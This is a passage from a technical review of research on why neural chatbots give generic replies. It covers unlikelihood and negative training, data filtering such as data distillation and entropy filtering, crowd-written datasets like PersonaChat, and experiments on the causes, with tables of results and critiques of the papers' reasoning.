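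Negative training brought the share of the most common reply close to the human level. On telephone conversations, it fell from 37% to 10%, the same as for people, and on subtitles it fell from 20% to 0.6%, compared with 0.5% for people. Perplexity rose from 42.8 to 44.3 on telephone conversations and from 70.8 to 75.7 on subtitles.

The first attempts also produced long, ungrammatical replies. Every discouraged reply contained the end marker, so the chatbot learned to avoid stopping. Removing the penalty on that marker entirely made replies extremely short, so He and Glass reduced it to a tenth instead. Some of the later replies were fluent but unrelated to the message. For example, when a caller talking about dogs mentioned that "these are long haired", the chatbot answered that it had been in very good shape.

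Four people compared 300 replies per dataset from before and after negative training. They preferred the new replies by 36% to 18% on telephone conversations, 21% to 14% on technical help for Ubuntu, and 23% to 19% on subtitles. The rest were ties. He and Glass called all three margins significant, but the subtitle margin is only about 68 preferences to 57 and could easily be chance.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, penalised individual words. At each position, their loss is

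−log p(y) − α × Σ log(1 − p(c))

Here y is the real next word, c stands for each word in a list of discouraged words, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In the basic version, the list contains every word that has already occurred in the text, except y. This discourages repetition and also frequent words, because they are likely to have occurred already.

### What two of these losses do to the word "I"

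Suppose people begin half of their replies to a certain message with "I", and a model has learned this exactly. The model computes a score for each word and converts the scores into probabilities. If a word has probability p, ordinary training raises its score in proportion to 1 − p when the person used that word, and lowers it in proportion to p when they didn't. For "I", the two changes are +0.5 and −0.5. They occur equally often and cancel out, so the probability stays at 50%.

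Suppose that "I" is four-fifths as common as the most common word, so Jiang and colleagues' loss gives it a weight of about 0.2, and that the other possible words have weights of about 1. For Welleck and colleagues' loss, suppose that α is 1 and that "I" is on the list of discouraged words because it occurs in the message.

| Loss | Change when "I" is the real word | Change when it isn't | Probability of "I" after training |
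|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary likelihood | +0.5 | −0.5 | 50% |
| Frequency-aware | +0.1 | −0.5 | 17% |
| Unlikelihood | +0.5 | −1.0 | 33% |

The frequency-aware loss gives little weight to most cases where "I" is the right word, while unlikelihood doubles the correction when "I" is wrong. Both make the model's probability for "I" too low. This can still improve the replies, because greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word, will now often pick a different one. In this example, the new losses compensate for greedy decoding rather than correct an error in what the model had learned.

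The calculation also shows why negative training is harder to control. When it discourages a word with probability p, it lowers the word's score in proportion to 1 − p, so the push gets stronger as the word becomes less likely. At a probability of 5%, the push is 0.95. The extra push from unlikelihood is αp, which is 0.05 at the same probability if α is 1, and it shrinks toward zero as the word becomes less likely.

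### Was the likelihood at fault?

Welleck and colleagues concluded that the likelihood objective itself caused dull and repetitive text. They tested this by having models continue passages from Wikipedia articles. With greedy decoding, 44% of the four-word sequences in the ordinary model's continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. Unlikelihood training lowered this to 28%, and to 6% after further training on the model's own continuations. Perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. When both models used beam search, crowd workers preferred the unlikelihood model's continuations in 82% of comparisons.

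The ordinary model's top predictions included only 11,800 different words, compared with 19,800 in the real text. But a perfect model's top predictions would also leave out many rare words, so the gap doesn't show that the ordinary model's probabilities were wrong.

A group led by Margaret Li at Facebook applied the method to chatbots in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019). They penalised words that the chatbot had recently used more often than people do, in proportion to the excess. Their results also allow a comparison with sampling. In this table, frequent words are those that make up 40% of human usage, and the rarest are those that make up 10%. F1 measures how many words a reply shares with the real one.

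| System | Frequent words | Rarest words | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40.0% | 10.0% | – | – |
| Ordinary training | 49.1% | 6.8% | 11.4 | 0.199 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 10 | 45.9% | 5.8% | 11.9 | 0.201 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 100 | 43.0% | 7.1% | 12.5 | 0.190 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 1,000 | 39.9% | 7.3% | 14.4 | 0.174 |
| Ordinary training, sampling | 39.4% | 10.1% | 11.4 | 0.141 |

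The strongest penalty reduced the model's use of frequent words to the human level. Margaret Li and colleagues described the drawback as small, but perplexity rose by about a quarter, and the model still used the rarest words too seldom. Sampling from the unchanged model matched human use of both frequent and rare words almost exactly. This model had already learned how often people use these words, and the distortion came from decoding.

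Sampled replies shared fewer words with the real replies, as measured by F1, and Margaret Li and colleagues counted this against sampling. F1 has the same weakness as BLEU, but some of the drop may reflect less relevant replies. In a separate test, people significantly preferred chatbots trained with the vocabulary penalty for a long conversation. The test compared them only with ordinary training and beam search, so it doesn't show whether changing the training was better than changing the decoding.

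How much fluency and relevance a chatbot loses seems to depend on where the training method gets its examples. Liu and colleagues' chatbot learned only from sentences people had written, and it stayed fluent. Negative training and adversarial rewards score the chatbot's own replies, and a low score doesn't indicate what to say instead. Both had to be combined with likelihood training to keep the chatbot fluent.

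### What is still in use

Of these ideas, reinforcement learning has lasted best. Developers of assistants in 2025 and 2026 still start with maximum-likelihood training on large amounts of text, then commonly use policy-gradient methods related to those of 2016. The reward now often comes from a model that predicts which answers people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers also still train models to avoid bad answers. Direct preference optimisation, a common method, trains a model to make a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one.

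Fewer researchers adopted the special losses. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) combined unlikelihood with reinforcement learning, and *Empathetic Dialogue Generation via Sensitive Emotion Recognition and Sensible Knowledge Selection* (2022) added Jiang and colleagues' frequency-aware loss to the ordinary one. *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (2023) still included unlikelihood in the background to new dialogue methods. Published descriptions of large assistants rarely mention either loss, or a classifier for telling the model's answers from human ones.

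## Cleaning and redesigning the training conversations, 2017 to 2020

From 2017, several groups changed the training conversations themselves, rather than giving generic examples less weight as Liu and colleagues had done. Some removed unconnected or generic exchanges from existing collections, and others had people write new conversations.

Better data should prevent generic replies if poor data caused them, but it can also prevent them when the cause is something else. In the earlier example, "I don't know" at 5% beat 47 specific replies at 2% each. Deleting every "I don't know" from the training data would make a program that picks the most probable reply choose a specific one, even though nothing was wrong with the original conversations. Removing generic replies can therefore make up for a fault in decoding, just as the frequency-aware loss can. Better tests are what a chatbot says once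 the usual stock replies are gone, and whether one trained on clean conversations is still generic.

### Cleaning up subtitles

Lison and Bibauw kept all the subtitle pairs but trained a network to rate each one, and multiplied the pair's training loss by its rating. To find examples of good pairs, they matched subtitles with scripts to identify the speakers. They selected pairs in which one of two speakers answers the other, and excluded any that contained characters' names or words outside the vocabulary. This left 95,624 pairs, about 0.1% of the collection. The rating network learned to tell these from pairs with a random reply.

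None of these rules excludes "I don't know", so the ratings mainly target unconnected lines and unexplained names. Lison and Bibauw also tested the ratings only on programs that select an existing reply. With the ratings, the share of times the program picked the real reply out of ten candidates rose from 44% to 47% for film scripts and from 52% to 56% for theatre plays. Human judges scored its replies 3.04 out of 5 for consistency with the conversation, compared with 2.97 without the ratings, a difference that could easily be chance. In one example, the answer to "Are you all right?" changed from "No thanks, not hungry. Harry Dunne." to the better but more commonplace "Yes I'm fine. Everything is ok."

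Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017), in *Data Distillation for Controlling Specificity in Dialogue Generation*, removed generic replies directly. They trained a sequence-to-sequence model on 45.2 million subtitle examples, had it answer a million of the training messages by greedy decoding, and listed every reply that occurred more than 100 times. They then gave each training example a score:

R(e) = max cos(e, e′)

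Here e is the encoder's summary of the example, e′ is its summary of a listed reply, and the score uses the most similar listed reply. Li and colleagues deleted roughly the highest-scoring tenth of the examples, trained a new model from scratch on the rest, and repeated the process until they had eight models.

They explained the idea with a program that chooses fruit. In its data, people pick apples 30% of the time, oranges 25%, and three kinds of berry 15% each. The program always picks an apple. Without the apples it always picks an orange, and only after the oranges have gone too does it reach the berries. Much the same happened with the replies:

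| Model | Training examples | Most common reply | Uses per million | Distinct-2 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.2 million | "i don't know what you are talking about" | 145,575 | 1.57% | 33.2 |
| 2 | 40.6 million | "i'm not in the mood" | 54,227 | 2.81% | 33.3 |
| 3 | 35.7 million | "i'm not an idiot" | 41,139 | 3.22% | 33.7 |
| 4 | 32.7 million | "i'm not from around here" | 30,378 | 3.60% | 34.3 |
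| 8 | 22.8 million | not given | – | 5.01% | 37.2 |

Each new model had its own stock replies, though it used them less often. This is to be expected if greedy decoding is a large part of the problem, because some reply is always the most probable. The new stock replies also fit fewer messages. When asked what had caused an explosion, the first model replied that it had no idea, while the seventh gave "a meteor disturbance" as the cause. Li and colleagues noted that the later models were more likely to give confusing or irrelevant replies.

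A single round of deletion improved the replies. Crowd workers who ranked replies to 200 messages preferred the second model to the first by 62% to 38%. The workers didn't judge the later models separately. Li and colleagues wanted to keep some generic replies, since people also use them when they haven't understood something, so they used reinforcement learning to train a program to pick one of the eight models for each message. The reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely the reply was to be human. The program picked the first model for 16% of messages, usually vague ones. Judges preferred the combined system to the first model by 64% to 28%.

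The share of replies that a classifier mistook for human rose only from 5.8% to 8.8% with the combined system. Simply sampling replies reached 38.4% in the same paper, but the sampled replies were much harder to tell apart from randomly chosen human replies, as in the adversarial experiments.

### Keeping only coherent pairs

Xu, Dušek and colleagues (2018), in *Better Conversations by Modeling, Filtering, and Optimizing for Coherence and Diversity*, kept subtitle pairs in which the reply was on the same subject as the three turns before it. They added up the embeddings of the words in the context x, did the same for the reply y, and compared the two sums:

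C(x, y) = cos(Σ wⱼxⱼ, Σ vᵢyᵢ)

The weights wⱼ and vᵢ are 0 for names, punctuation and very common words, and 1 for all other words. The scores averaged about 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Xu and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.68, about two standard deviations above the mean, so only a few percent of pairs passed. Pairs that scored between 0.4 and 0.6 were coherent but very dull, and pairs with lower scores made less sense.

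They trained the same models on 2 million filtered pairs and on 2 million unfiltered ones. This table shows the results for an ordinary sequence-to-sequence model with attention, tested on unfiltered conversations:

| Training data | Different sentences in the data | Different sentences in the model's replies | Distinct-2 of replies | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 83.8% | 25.6% | 14.2% | 1.32 |
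| Filtered | 89.3% | 92.7% | 41.8% | 1.79 |

The filter made the model's replies far more varied, even though it made the training data only slightly more varied. It mainly changed how closely each reply was connected to its context, raising the average coherence score from 0.390 to 0.801. A shortage of varied replies in the subtitles therefore can't explain the large gain in reply variety. As with topic words, a context that narrows down the reply makes the model more likely to give a specific one.

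But replies that score high for coherence often repeat the context's words. In one training pair that scored over 0.9, someone says that a thing itches a bit at first, and the reply is "of course it itches!" On unfiltered conversations, the model trained on filtered data gave replies with an average coherence of 0.758, about twice that of the real replies. A chatbot can score this high by echoing the user, a fault that Ritter and colleagues had to correct in their translation system.

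Xu and colleagues also built a latent-variable model that takes the desired coherence score as an extra input, and trained one version on the unfiltered pairs. The share of distinct sentences in its output was 28.2% when they gave it the true score of each real reply, and 79.7% when they always set the score to 1.0. The noisy subtitles were therefore enough for the model to learn more varied replies, which it produced when the input score was high. But Xu and colleagues used only automatic measures, so it is unclear whether people would have preferred the new replies.

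### Filtering by entropy

Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, questioned the coherence filter because good replies are often not similar to what came before. They removed utterances that were paired with too many different partners. They measured this with entropy, here the uncertainty about an utterance's partner. For a message s, the entropy of its replies t is

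H(s) = −Σ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s)

For a reply t, the entropy of the messages s that it follows is

H(t) = −Σ p(s | t) log₂ p(s | t)

The probabilities come from counting pairs in the data. The first formula finds messages with many replies (one-to-many), and the second finds replies that follow many messages (many-to-one).

Suppose "What did you do today?" occurs four times and gets four different replies. Each reply has a probability of 1/4, and log₂(1/4) is −2, so the entropy of the replies is 4 × (1/4) × 2, or 2 bits. If two of the four replies were identical, it would be 1.5 bits. If "I don't know" follows eight different messages once each, the entropy of those messages is 3 bits. If a question always gets the same answer, the entropy of its replies is zero.

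An utterance that occurs only once also has an entropy of zero, however vague it is. The main test data were practice conversations for learners of English, which Li, Su and colleagues described in *DailyDialog* (2017). Most of the utterances occurred only once, and about 87% had zero entropy. Csaky and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar sentences, such as greetings that differ only in the name, and calculating the entropy of each group. They grouped sentences either by the average of their word embeddings or with Sent2Vec, a program that turns whole sentences into vectors.

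| Method | Threshold | Removed for the message | Removed for the reply | Removed for either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 1 bit | 5.6% | 7.0% | 12.2% |
| Groups, average embeddings | 3.5 bits | 5.4% | 7.1% | 12.0% |
| Groups, Sent2Vec | 3.5 bits | 6.5% | 8.5% | 14.3% |

The messages with the highest entropy were "yes" (7.06 bits), "thank you" (6.57) and "why?" (6.33). These messages are common because they are useful, so the filter removes some good conversation along with empty replies.

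Csaky and colleagues trained a Transformer, a newer type of network built entirely on attention, and used greedy decoding. They compared the versions on 17 automatic measures, using unfiltered test conversations. Filtering by exact wording worked best. The table shows those results when the model's loss on separate validation data was lowest, with BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Replies | Words per reply | Entropy per word | Distinct-2 | BLEU |
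|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, all data | 8.6 | 7.30 | 0.149 | 0.119 |
| Model, without high-entropy messages | 9.4 | 7.19 | 0.130 | 0.117 |
| Model, without high-entropy replies | 10.9 | 7.67 | 0.150 | 0.146 |
| Model, without either | 9.8 | 7.44 | 0.138 | 0.136 |
| Human | 14.1 | 8.39 | 0.362 | 1 |
| Random human | 13.5 | 8.40 | 0.379 | 0.125 |

Removing high-entropy replies worked best, and the resulting model beat the ordinary one on 16 of the 17 measures. But longer replies tend to score better on several of these measures, and distinct-2 hardly changed. Removing open-ended messages helped less, although Csaky and colleagues had expected them to be the bigger problem. This fits the earlier arithmetic, because deleting a generic reply directly lowers its probability, while deleting an open-ended message does not.

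Training the ordinary model for 150 passes through the data made a much bigger difference than filtering. Its distinct-2 doubled to 0.297, and its BLEU rose to 0.315. The filtered model then scored 0.289 on distinct-2 and 0.328 on BLEU. Csaky and colleagues suspected that the high scores came partly from memorising, since many messages appeared in both the training and the test data.

The filter had a much weaker effect on noisier data. For the Cornell film scripts, removing high-entropy replies raised distinct-2 from 0.0010 to 0.0032, compared with 0.31 for human replies. On 220,000 Twitter examples, distinct-2 fell from 0.0062 to 0.0046, while the average reply grew from 21 to 29 words, about twice the human length.

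The last row of the table shows the limits of the measures. Random human replies matched real ones on length, entropy per word and distinct-2, because these measures don't take the message into account. BLEU separated the two on DailyDialog, but on Twitter the random replies scored higher (0.084) than any of the models. Csaky and colleagues left a proper human evaluation for later. Khayrallah and Sedoc replicated the work, also comparing the filter with careful tuning, and found that people rated the filtered model's replies more interesting but less fluent and coherent.

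Filtering remained in use for larger collections, including the Reddit conversations behind DialoGPT.

### Conversations written for the purpose

DailyDialog contains 13,118 conversations from language-learning websites. Each has two speakers, about eight turns, and usually one topic. The conversations don't have the unmarked changes of speaker and scene found in subtitles, but they are tidier than real ones. In 18% of them, someone answers a question and immediately asks another, and 28% end happily.

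The conversations in DailyDialog also seem to resemble one another closely. When Yanran Li and colleagues tested chatbots on them, the best program that copied replies from the training conversations had a BLEU of 0.194, compared with 0.009 for the best network that wrote its own. Chatbots trained on such tidy data still gave dull replies. When someone said that they tried to eat only fruit, vegetables and chicken, the ordinary Transformer that Khayrallah and Sedoc trained on DailyDialog replied, "I don't know what to eat." Its distinct-2 was 11.6%, compared with 38.9% for people. Noise from subtitles or Twitter therefore can't be the whole explanation for generic replies.

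PersonaChat, which Zhang, Dinan and colleagues introduced in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018), gave the speakers something specific to talk about. Crowd workers wrote 1,155 short character descriptions, with sentences such as "I am a vegetarian" and "I like swimming". Other workers then chatted in pairs, each playing one of these characters and trying to get to know the other. They produced 10,907 conversations. At first they talked too much about themselves, so Zhang and colleagues told them to ask questions as well. The program also rejected messages that copied the description.

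Crowd workers then chatted with different systems and rated how engaging they were, from one to five:

| System | Training data | Engaging |
|---|---|---|
| Writes replies | Twitter | 1.75 |
| Writes replies | Subtitles (2018 version) | 2.13 |
| Writes replies, no persona | PersonaChat | 3.18 |
| Writes replies, with persona | PersonaChat | 3.13 |
| Selects replies, no persona | Subtitles (2009 version) | 2.22 |
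| Selects replies, no persona | PersonaChat | 3.88 |
| Selects replies, with persona | PersonaChat | 3.50 |
| Human | – | 4.25 |

Changing the training conversations made a large difference, while giving the chatbot a persona made it slightly more consistent but no more engaging. But the comparison favored PersonaChat, because the judges also played characters and were getting to know a stranger, as people did in its conversations. People rarely talk like this with friends, and it can be obvious that the workers are trying to mention their assigned facts. In one conversation, a worker whose character likes Cheetos is told that people without children get to keep all the popcorn, and answers, "And Cheetos at the moment!"

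In *Wizard of Wikipedia*, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) built conversations around facts instead. One worker, the wizard, saw Wikipedia passages related to the conversation, while the other played a curious learner and could not see them. Before each reply, the wizard marked the sentence the reply would draw on, or chose none. The workers produced 22,311 conversations on 1,365 topics, including Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger.

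The marked sentences solved a problem with the restaurant tips that Ghazvininejad and colleagues had used, where nothing in the data showed which tip, if any, was relevant to a reply. Dinan and colleagues could train a model to choose a fact as well as to write the reply:

loss = (1 − λ) × reply loss + λ × fact-choice loss

The best model for choosing facts picked the same sentence as the wizard about 25% of the time, compared with under 3% for a random choice, though another sentence might often have done just as well. *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020) reports that systems with access to these facts did better than systems without them in both automatic and human evaluations. The drawback is that one speaker is always an expert who wants to inform the other, whereas much ordinary conversation contains no facts that Wikipedia could supply.

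In *More Diverse Dialogue Datasets via Diversity-Informed Data Collection*, Stasaski, Yang and Hearst (2020) changed who wrote the conversations but kept the task the same. Their program collected two conversations from each of ten workers, then measured how different each worker's sentences were from those collected so far. One version kept the seven workers with the most unusual sentences and replaced the rest, while another kept everyone who scored above the average. They tried three definitions of unusual: distance from the average sentence vector, improbable three-word sequences, and rare words.

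Stasaski and colleagues simulated this on an existing collection of 25,000 conversations by 810 workers, stopping each trial at 10,000 utterances. Over 100 trials, their method gave more varied data than keeping workers at random. Models trained on the selected data were also better at writing replies and recognising emotions. But they judged the data's variety by the same measures the program used to choose workers, and the program can't distinguish an original sentence from a careless one. They assumed that the existing conversations were of good quality, and warned that collecting new ones this way might need extra checks.

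### Simulating more replies to each message

Most training messages come with only one reply, although many others would make sense. In *SMRT Chatbots*, Khayrallah and Sedoc used a paraphrasing program to generate more. For example, it could reword the reply "You are going to take courses?" in many ways, and the chatbot trained on a new version each time it went through the data.

Write x for the message, y for the real reply and y′ for the paraphrase. At each position, the loss covers every word v in the vocabulary:

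−Σ p_paraphraser(v | y, earlier words of y′) × log p_chatbot(v | x, earlier words of y′)

The chatbot therefore gets credit for each word in proportion to the probability the paraphraser assigns it, not only for the word the person used.

People preferred the new chatbot's replies to the ordinary one's by 43.5% to 35.8%, and distinct-2 rose to 17.4%. It replied "What kind of fruit do you prefer?" to the person who ate only fruit, vegetables and chicken.

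Khayrallah and Sedoc pointed out that a paraphrase of a good reply is also a good reply, but that other good replies can mean something entirely different. For example, paraphrasing "I went swimming" will never produce "I stayed at home". Paraphrasing alone also doesn't favor specific replies. If the program split every reply in the earlier example equally into ten versions, each version of "I don't know" would have a probability of 0.5% and each version of a specific reply 0.2%, so a generic reply would still be the most likely.

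The extra variety may instead have come from the model learning more English, since DailyDialog is a small collection. Training first on 200 million turns of subtitles had a similar effect, raising distinct-2 to 14.2%, and people had no clear preference between the two methods. This fits Serban and colleagues' suggestion that early chatbots had too little data. Yanran Li and colleagues had found that training first on subtitles lowered BLEU and led to irrelevant replies, but they used older networks and only 3 million subtitle examples. When Khayrallah and Sedoc combined subtitles with paraphrases, distinct-2 reached 17.9%, less than half the human level.

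## Experiments on the cause, 2017 to 2021

Most researchers argued for a cause by proposing a remedy and showing that it worked. This is weak evidence, because a remedy such as deleting generic replies can work by making up for a different fault. Between 2017 and 2021, four groups looked for the cause directly, through experiments or by analysing the mathematics of training.

### Shuffled translations

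The same kind of network that gave dull replies in conversation produced good translations. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, suspected that the data explained the difference. A message can have many equally good replies with different meanings, while good translations of a sentence all mean much the same thing. Mou, one of the group, had suggested this a year earlier but had not tested it.

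To test it, they made translation data more like conversation. They took 5.8 million English sentences with their German translations and shuffled the German side of some pairs, so that each of those English sentences was matched with a random German one. They trained a network at each level of shuffling and, for comparison, trained the same design on 221,000 exchanges from film scripts. They generated all the outputs using beam search with a beam size of 12.

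In this table, rarity is the average negative log-probability of the output's words, so a higher number means less common words. Entropy measures how widely the output spreads over the vocabulary.

| Output | Words | Share of human length | Rarity | Entropy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film dialogue, human | 14.4 | 100% | 8.79 | 8.91 | – |
| Film dialogue, model | 11.7 | 81.3% | 8.08 | 7.92 | 1.84 |
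| Translation, human | 21.5 | 100% | 11.4 | 10.2 | – |
| Translation, no shuffling | 21.2 | 98.9% | 11.1 | 9.98 | 27.2 |
| 25% shuffled | 21.0 | 97.9% | 10.9 | 9.81 | 24.4 |
| 50% shuffled | 20.7 | 96.6% | 10.8 | 9.66 | 21.1 |
| 75% shuffled | 19.9 | 92.6% | 10.6 | 9.39 | 17.2 |
| 100% shuffled | 15.9 | 74.0% | 9.34 | 4.46 | 0.02 |

Length, rarity and entropy all fell as the shuffling increased. Wei and colleagues concluded that having many plausible outputs could be one cause of short and meaningless replies.

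However, shuffling up to three quarters of the pairs had little effect on length. Only full shuffling shortened the output as much as film dialogue did. The results for rarity and entropy are less clear. With 75% of the pairs shuffled, the output scored 0.8 below human translations on both measures, compared with gaps of 0.7 and 1.0 in film dialogue. But the translation system already had gaps of 0.3 and 0.2 without any shuffling. Full shuffling cut entropy by more than half, leaving a much larger gap than in film dialogue.

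A rough calculation suggests why partial shuffling had so little effect. Suppose the best translation of a sentence has a probability of 10% in the clean data, and the most common German sentence makes up 0.1% of the German side. If a share r of the pairs is random, a model that has learned the data perfectly gives the translation a probability of (1 − r) × 10% and the common sentence about r × 0.1%. At 75% shuffling, that is 2.5% against 0.075%. The common sentence is more probable than the translation only when r is above 99%.

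Random pairing is therefore a poor imitation of a message with many valid replies. Shuffling some of the pairs spreads the wrong outputs over millions of sentences, so the right output remains more likely than any one of them. In conversation, the probability is divided among many good replies, so a single generic reply can be more likely than each of them. Shuffling all the pairs does make common sentences the most likely outputs, but only by removing every connection between input and output, whereas a real message nearly always provides some information about its reply.

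Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, used the same kind of shuffling, but to imitate errors in data collected from the web. They checked 200 German-English pairs from one such collection and found that 41% were not translations of each other. When they added as many shuffled pairs to a clean collection as it already contained, BLEU fell only from 27.2 to 25.3. Subtitles contain many neighbouring lines with no real connection, so shuffling resembles that defect more than it resembles a message with many good answers.

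A different kind of noise did far more damage. Khayrallah and Koehn added pairs whose English side was a copy of the German sentence. When these amounted to 5% of the clean data, BLEU dropped to 17.6. At 20%, the system copied 60% of the test sentences word for word. They attributed this to overfitting, meaning the network had learned the copied examples too closely. But copying also has the same advantage as "I don't know", because there is only one way to copy a sentence, while the probability of a correct translation is divided among many wordings. This explanation fits an earlier experiment they described, in which wider beams were more vulnerable to copied sentences.

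Wei and colleagues also tested whether the decoder's hidden state encoded the current position in the sentence, by trying to predict the position from it. On a scale where 1 means perfect prediction, the score was 0.87 for ordinary translation and only 0.17 for film dialogue, where replies were short. But it was 0.85 with full shuffling, where the output was shortest relative to human length, so low scores did not consistently go with short output. Wei and colleagues had no good explanation for this.

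### Ambiguity without shuffling

Some tasks are naturally more ambiguous than others, so researchers can study ambiguity without damaging the data. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, compared translation with grammar correction, using the same network design for both. They measured ambiguity by taking several human-written versions of each output, counting the edits needed to turn one into another, and dividing by the average length. The translations differed from one another much more than the corrections did.

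They also used an exact search, which is guaranteed to find the most probable output. In translation, beam search missed that output for more than a fifth of the sentences in every language pair, even with a beam of 500. In grammar correction, it never missed with a beam wider than ten. Widening the beam beyond four made translations much worse, because the model gave too much probability to short ones, but did not harm corrections. The correction model gave its most probable output 40% of the probability on average, while the translation model's thousand most probable outputs together had less than half for most sentences.

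The same pattern appeared within translation. The more human translations of a sentence differed, the less total probability the model assigned to its hundred best outputs (a correlation of −0.53).

This supports Wei and colleagues' conjecture better than their own experiment does, because all the outputs in the data were genuine. The evidence is still indirect, since neither task is conversation. Correcting a sentence is also easier in other ways, because the corrected sentence usually repeats most of the original.

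### Choosing words and ordering them

Wu and colleagues looked for the cause in the likelihood itself. They divided the writing of a reply into choosing its words and putting them in order. Write x for the message, y for the reply and S for the set of words in y. Then

log p(y | x) = log p(S | x) + log p(y | S, x)

This is always true, because a reply determines its own set of words. The equation is only a way of analysing what training rewards, since the network doesn't work in two steps.

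For the choice of words, they considered a message with K different replies in the data, and treated the words as independent of each other once the message is known. If n_w of the replies contain the word w, the total for this part is

Σ n_w log p(w | x)

Wu and colleagues considered a message with K possible replies. The likelihood of those replies is highest when the program gives each word a probability proportional to n_w, the number of times the word occurs in them. (The printed derivation omits n_w, which would make every word equally probable, but the conclusion follows once it is restored.) In their example, someone suggests adding *Metropolis* to a list of films. Several replies contain "film" and "is", while "background" and "director" occur in only one each. Wu and colleagues inferred that the program does best by using the common words. They added that the K replies share the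 available probability, so each can have only about 1/K. In translation, they took K to be close to 1.

For the order of the words, Bayes' theorem gives

log p(y | S, x) = log p(y | S) + log [p(x | y) / p(x | S)]

The first term measures how natural the order is, whatever the message. The second measures how much better the whole reply points to the message than its words alone do. Wu and colleagues argued that the second term hardly matters for specific replies, so training mainly teaches the model to produce grammatical sentences. They made three assumptions:

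- A generic reply follows so many messages that p(x | y) is close to zero for any one of them.
- Generic replies account for almost all the probability of the sentences that can be made from the words in S.
- A specific reply follows about K different messages, so p(x | y) is 1/K. Each line in a conversation is both a reply and a message, so they expected the two numbers to match.

With ε standing for the small quantities in the first two assumptions, the ordering part becomes

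log [p(y | S) / (p(y | S) + Kε)]

The message now matters only through K, the number of its replies.

The second assumption is hard to accept. Wu and colleagues estimated that the thousand most common words make up at least 69% of text, and from this that at least a third of the possible replies contain only common words. They counted all of these replies as generic, but "My brother lost the car" contains only common words and fits very few conversations. They also allowed replies that use only some of the words in S, although S is supposed to be the exact set of words in the reply.

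Even if every assumption held, the argument would describe the probabilities in the data, which a perfect model would reproduce. It therefore gives good reasons why the most probable reply is generic, but doesn't show that training distorts the model.

### A loss that compares two replies

Wu and colleagues' remedy was to add a ranking loss. For each message x and real reply y, the program also picks a random reply y⁻ from the training data. The full loss is

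−log p(y | x) + λ × max(0, γ + log p(y⁻ | x) − log p(y | x))

λ was set to 0.1 and γ to 0.18. Since e^0.18 is about 1.2, the extra term is zero whenever the model gives the real reply at least 1.2 times the probability of the random one.

Write G for the gradient of log p(y | x), the direction in which changing the weights raises the real reply's probability fastest, and G⁻ for the same quantity for the random reply. Differentiating the loss gives two cases:

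- If the real reply is ahead by at least the margin, the gradient is −G, as in ordinary training.
- If it isn't, the gradient is −(1 + λ)G + λG⁻.

Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, so in the second case it raises the real reply's probability 10% more strongly than usual and lowers the random reply's probability with a tenth of the usual strength. The paper prints the two cases the wrong way round.

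The loss penalises generic replies because they turn up often in a random draw and are fairly probable after almost any message. A specific reply to some other message is usually too improbable to trigger a penalty. As written, the loss compares whole replies without adjusting for length, so it may also penalise replies just for being short.

Wu and colleagues trained their models on 6 million pairs from Douban, a Chinese social network. For each of 100 messages, three people labelled ten replies from each system. The middle category, "acceptable", included generic replies.

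| System | Informative | Acceptable | Unusable | Distinct-2 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence with attention | 27.0% | 20.5% | 52.5% | 0.285 | 110.0 |
| The same, with mutual information | 28.2% | 19.9% | 51.9% | 0.312 | 110.0 |
| Latent variable | 30.0% | 19.2% | 50.8% | 0.329 | 96.9 |
| Ranking loss | 36.4% | 15.4% | 48.2% | 0.358 | 85.6 |
| Ranking loss and mutual information | 33.9% | 18.8% | 47.4% | 0.345 | 85.6 |

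The ranking loss clearly produced more informative replies. But more than half of the ordinary model's replies were irrelevant or ungrammatical, so being generic was not its main fault. Wu and colleagues wrote that most of its usable replies fell in the middle category, but their own figures show more in the informative category.

They concluded that the problem comes from learning rather than the search for a reply, because mutual information, which they applied only when choosing replies, helped so little. This doesn't follow, because they used a beam of ten and labelled ten replies per message. If those were all the replies the search found, reranking could change their order but not the share that was informative. Li and colleagues had used a beam of 200 because short lists contain few good alternatives.

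The perplexities are another reason for doubt. Ordinary training directly targets the probability of real replies, so adding a penalty shouldn't normally raise that probability by this much. Wu and colleagues noticed that the new model learned faster. Every model went through the data seven times, but training with the ranking loss took twice as long. The ordinary model may not have been trained well enough, and some of the gain in informative replies may have come from a better fit to the data.

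The paper's appendix gives example replies to randomly chosen messages, and the results are mixed. When someone announced the birth of a child, the ordinary model's replies included "born baby". The ranking model's best two were "ok" and "Cheers!", which are better but not specific.

### Overconfidence

By 2018 there were enough explanations to classify. Jiang and de Rijke found three in common use and added a fourth:

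- **Lack of variability.** The model has no good way to vary what it says. Latent variables were the usual remedy.
- **The wrong objective.** Looking only at the probability of the reply given the message favours certain replies. Mutual information was the remedy.
- **A weak signal from the message.** Attention may settle on a few words of the message and miss the rest. The remedy was to use several attention mechanisms at once, so that each could pick up a different aspect.
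- **Overconfidence.** The model gives too much probability to a few words.

They suggested that as a reply gets longer, the message has less influence on it, so a bad choice of word affects the words after it and the model becomes increasingly overconfident.

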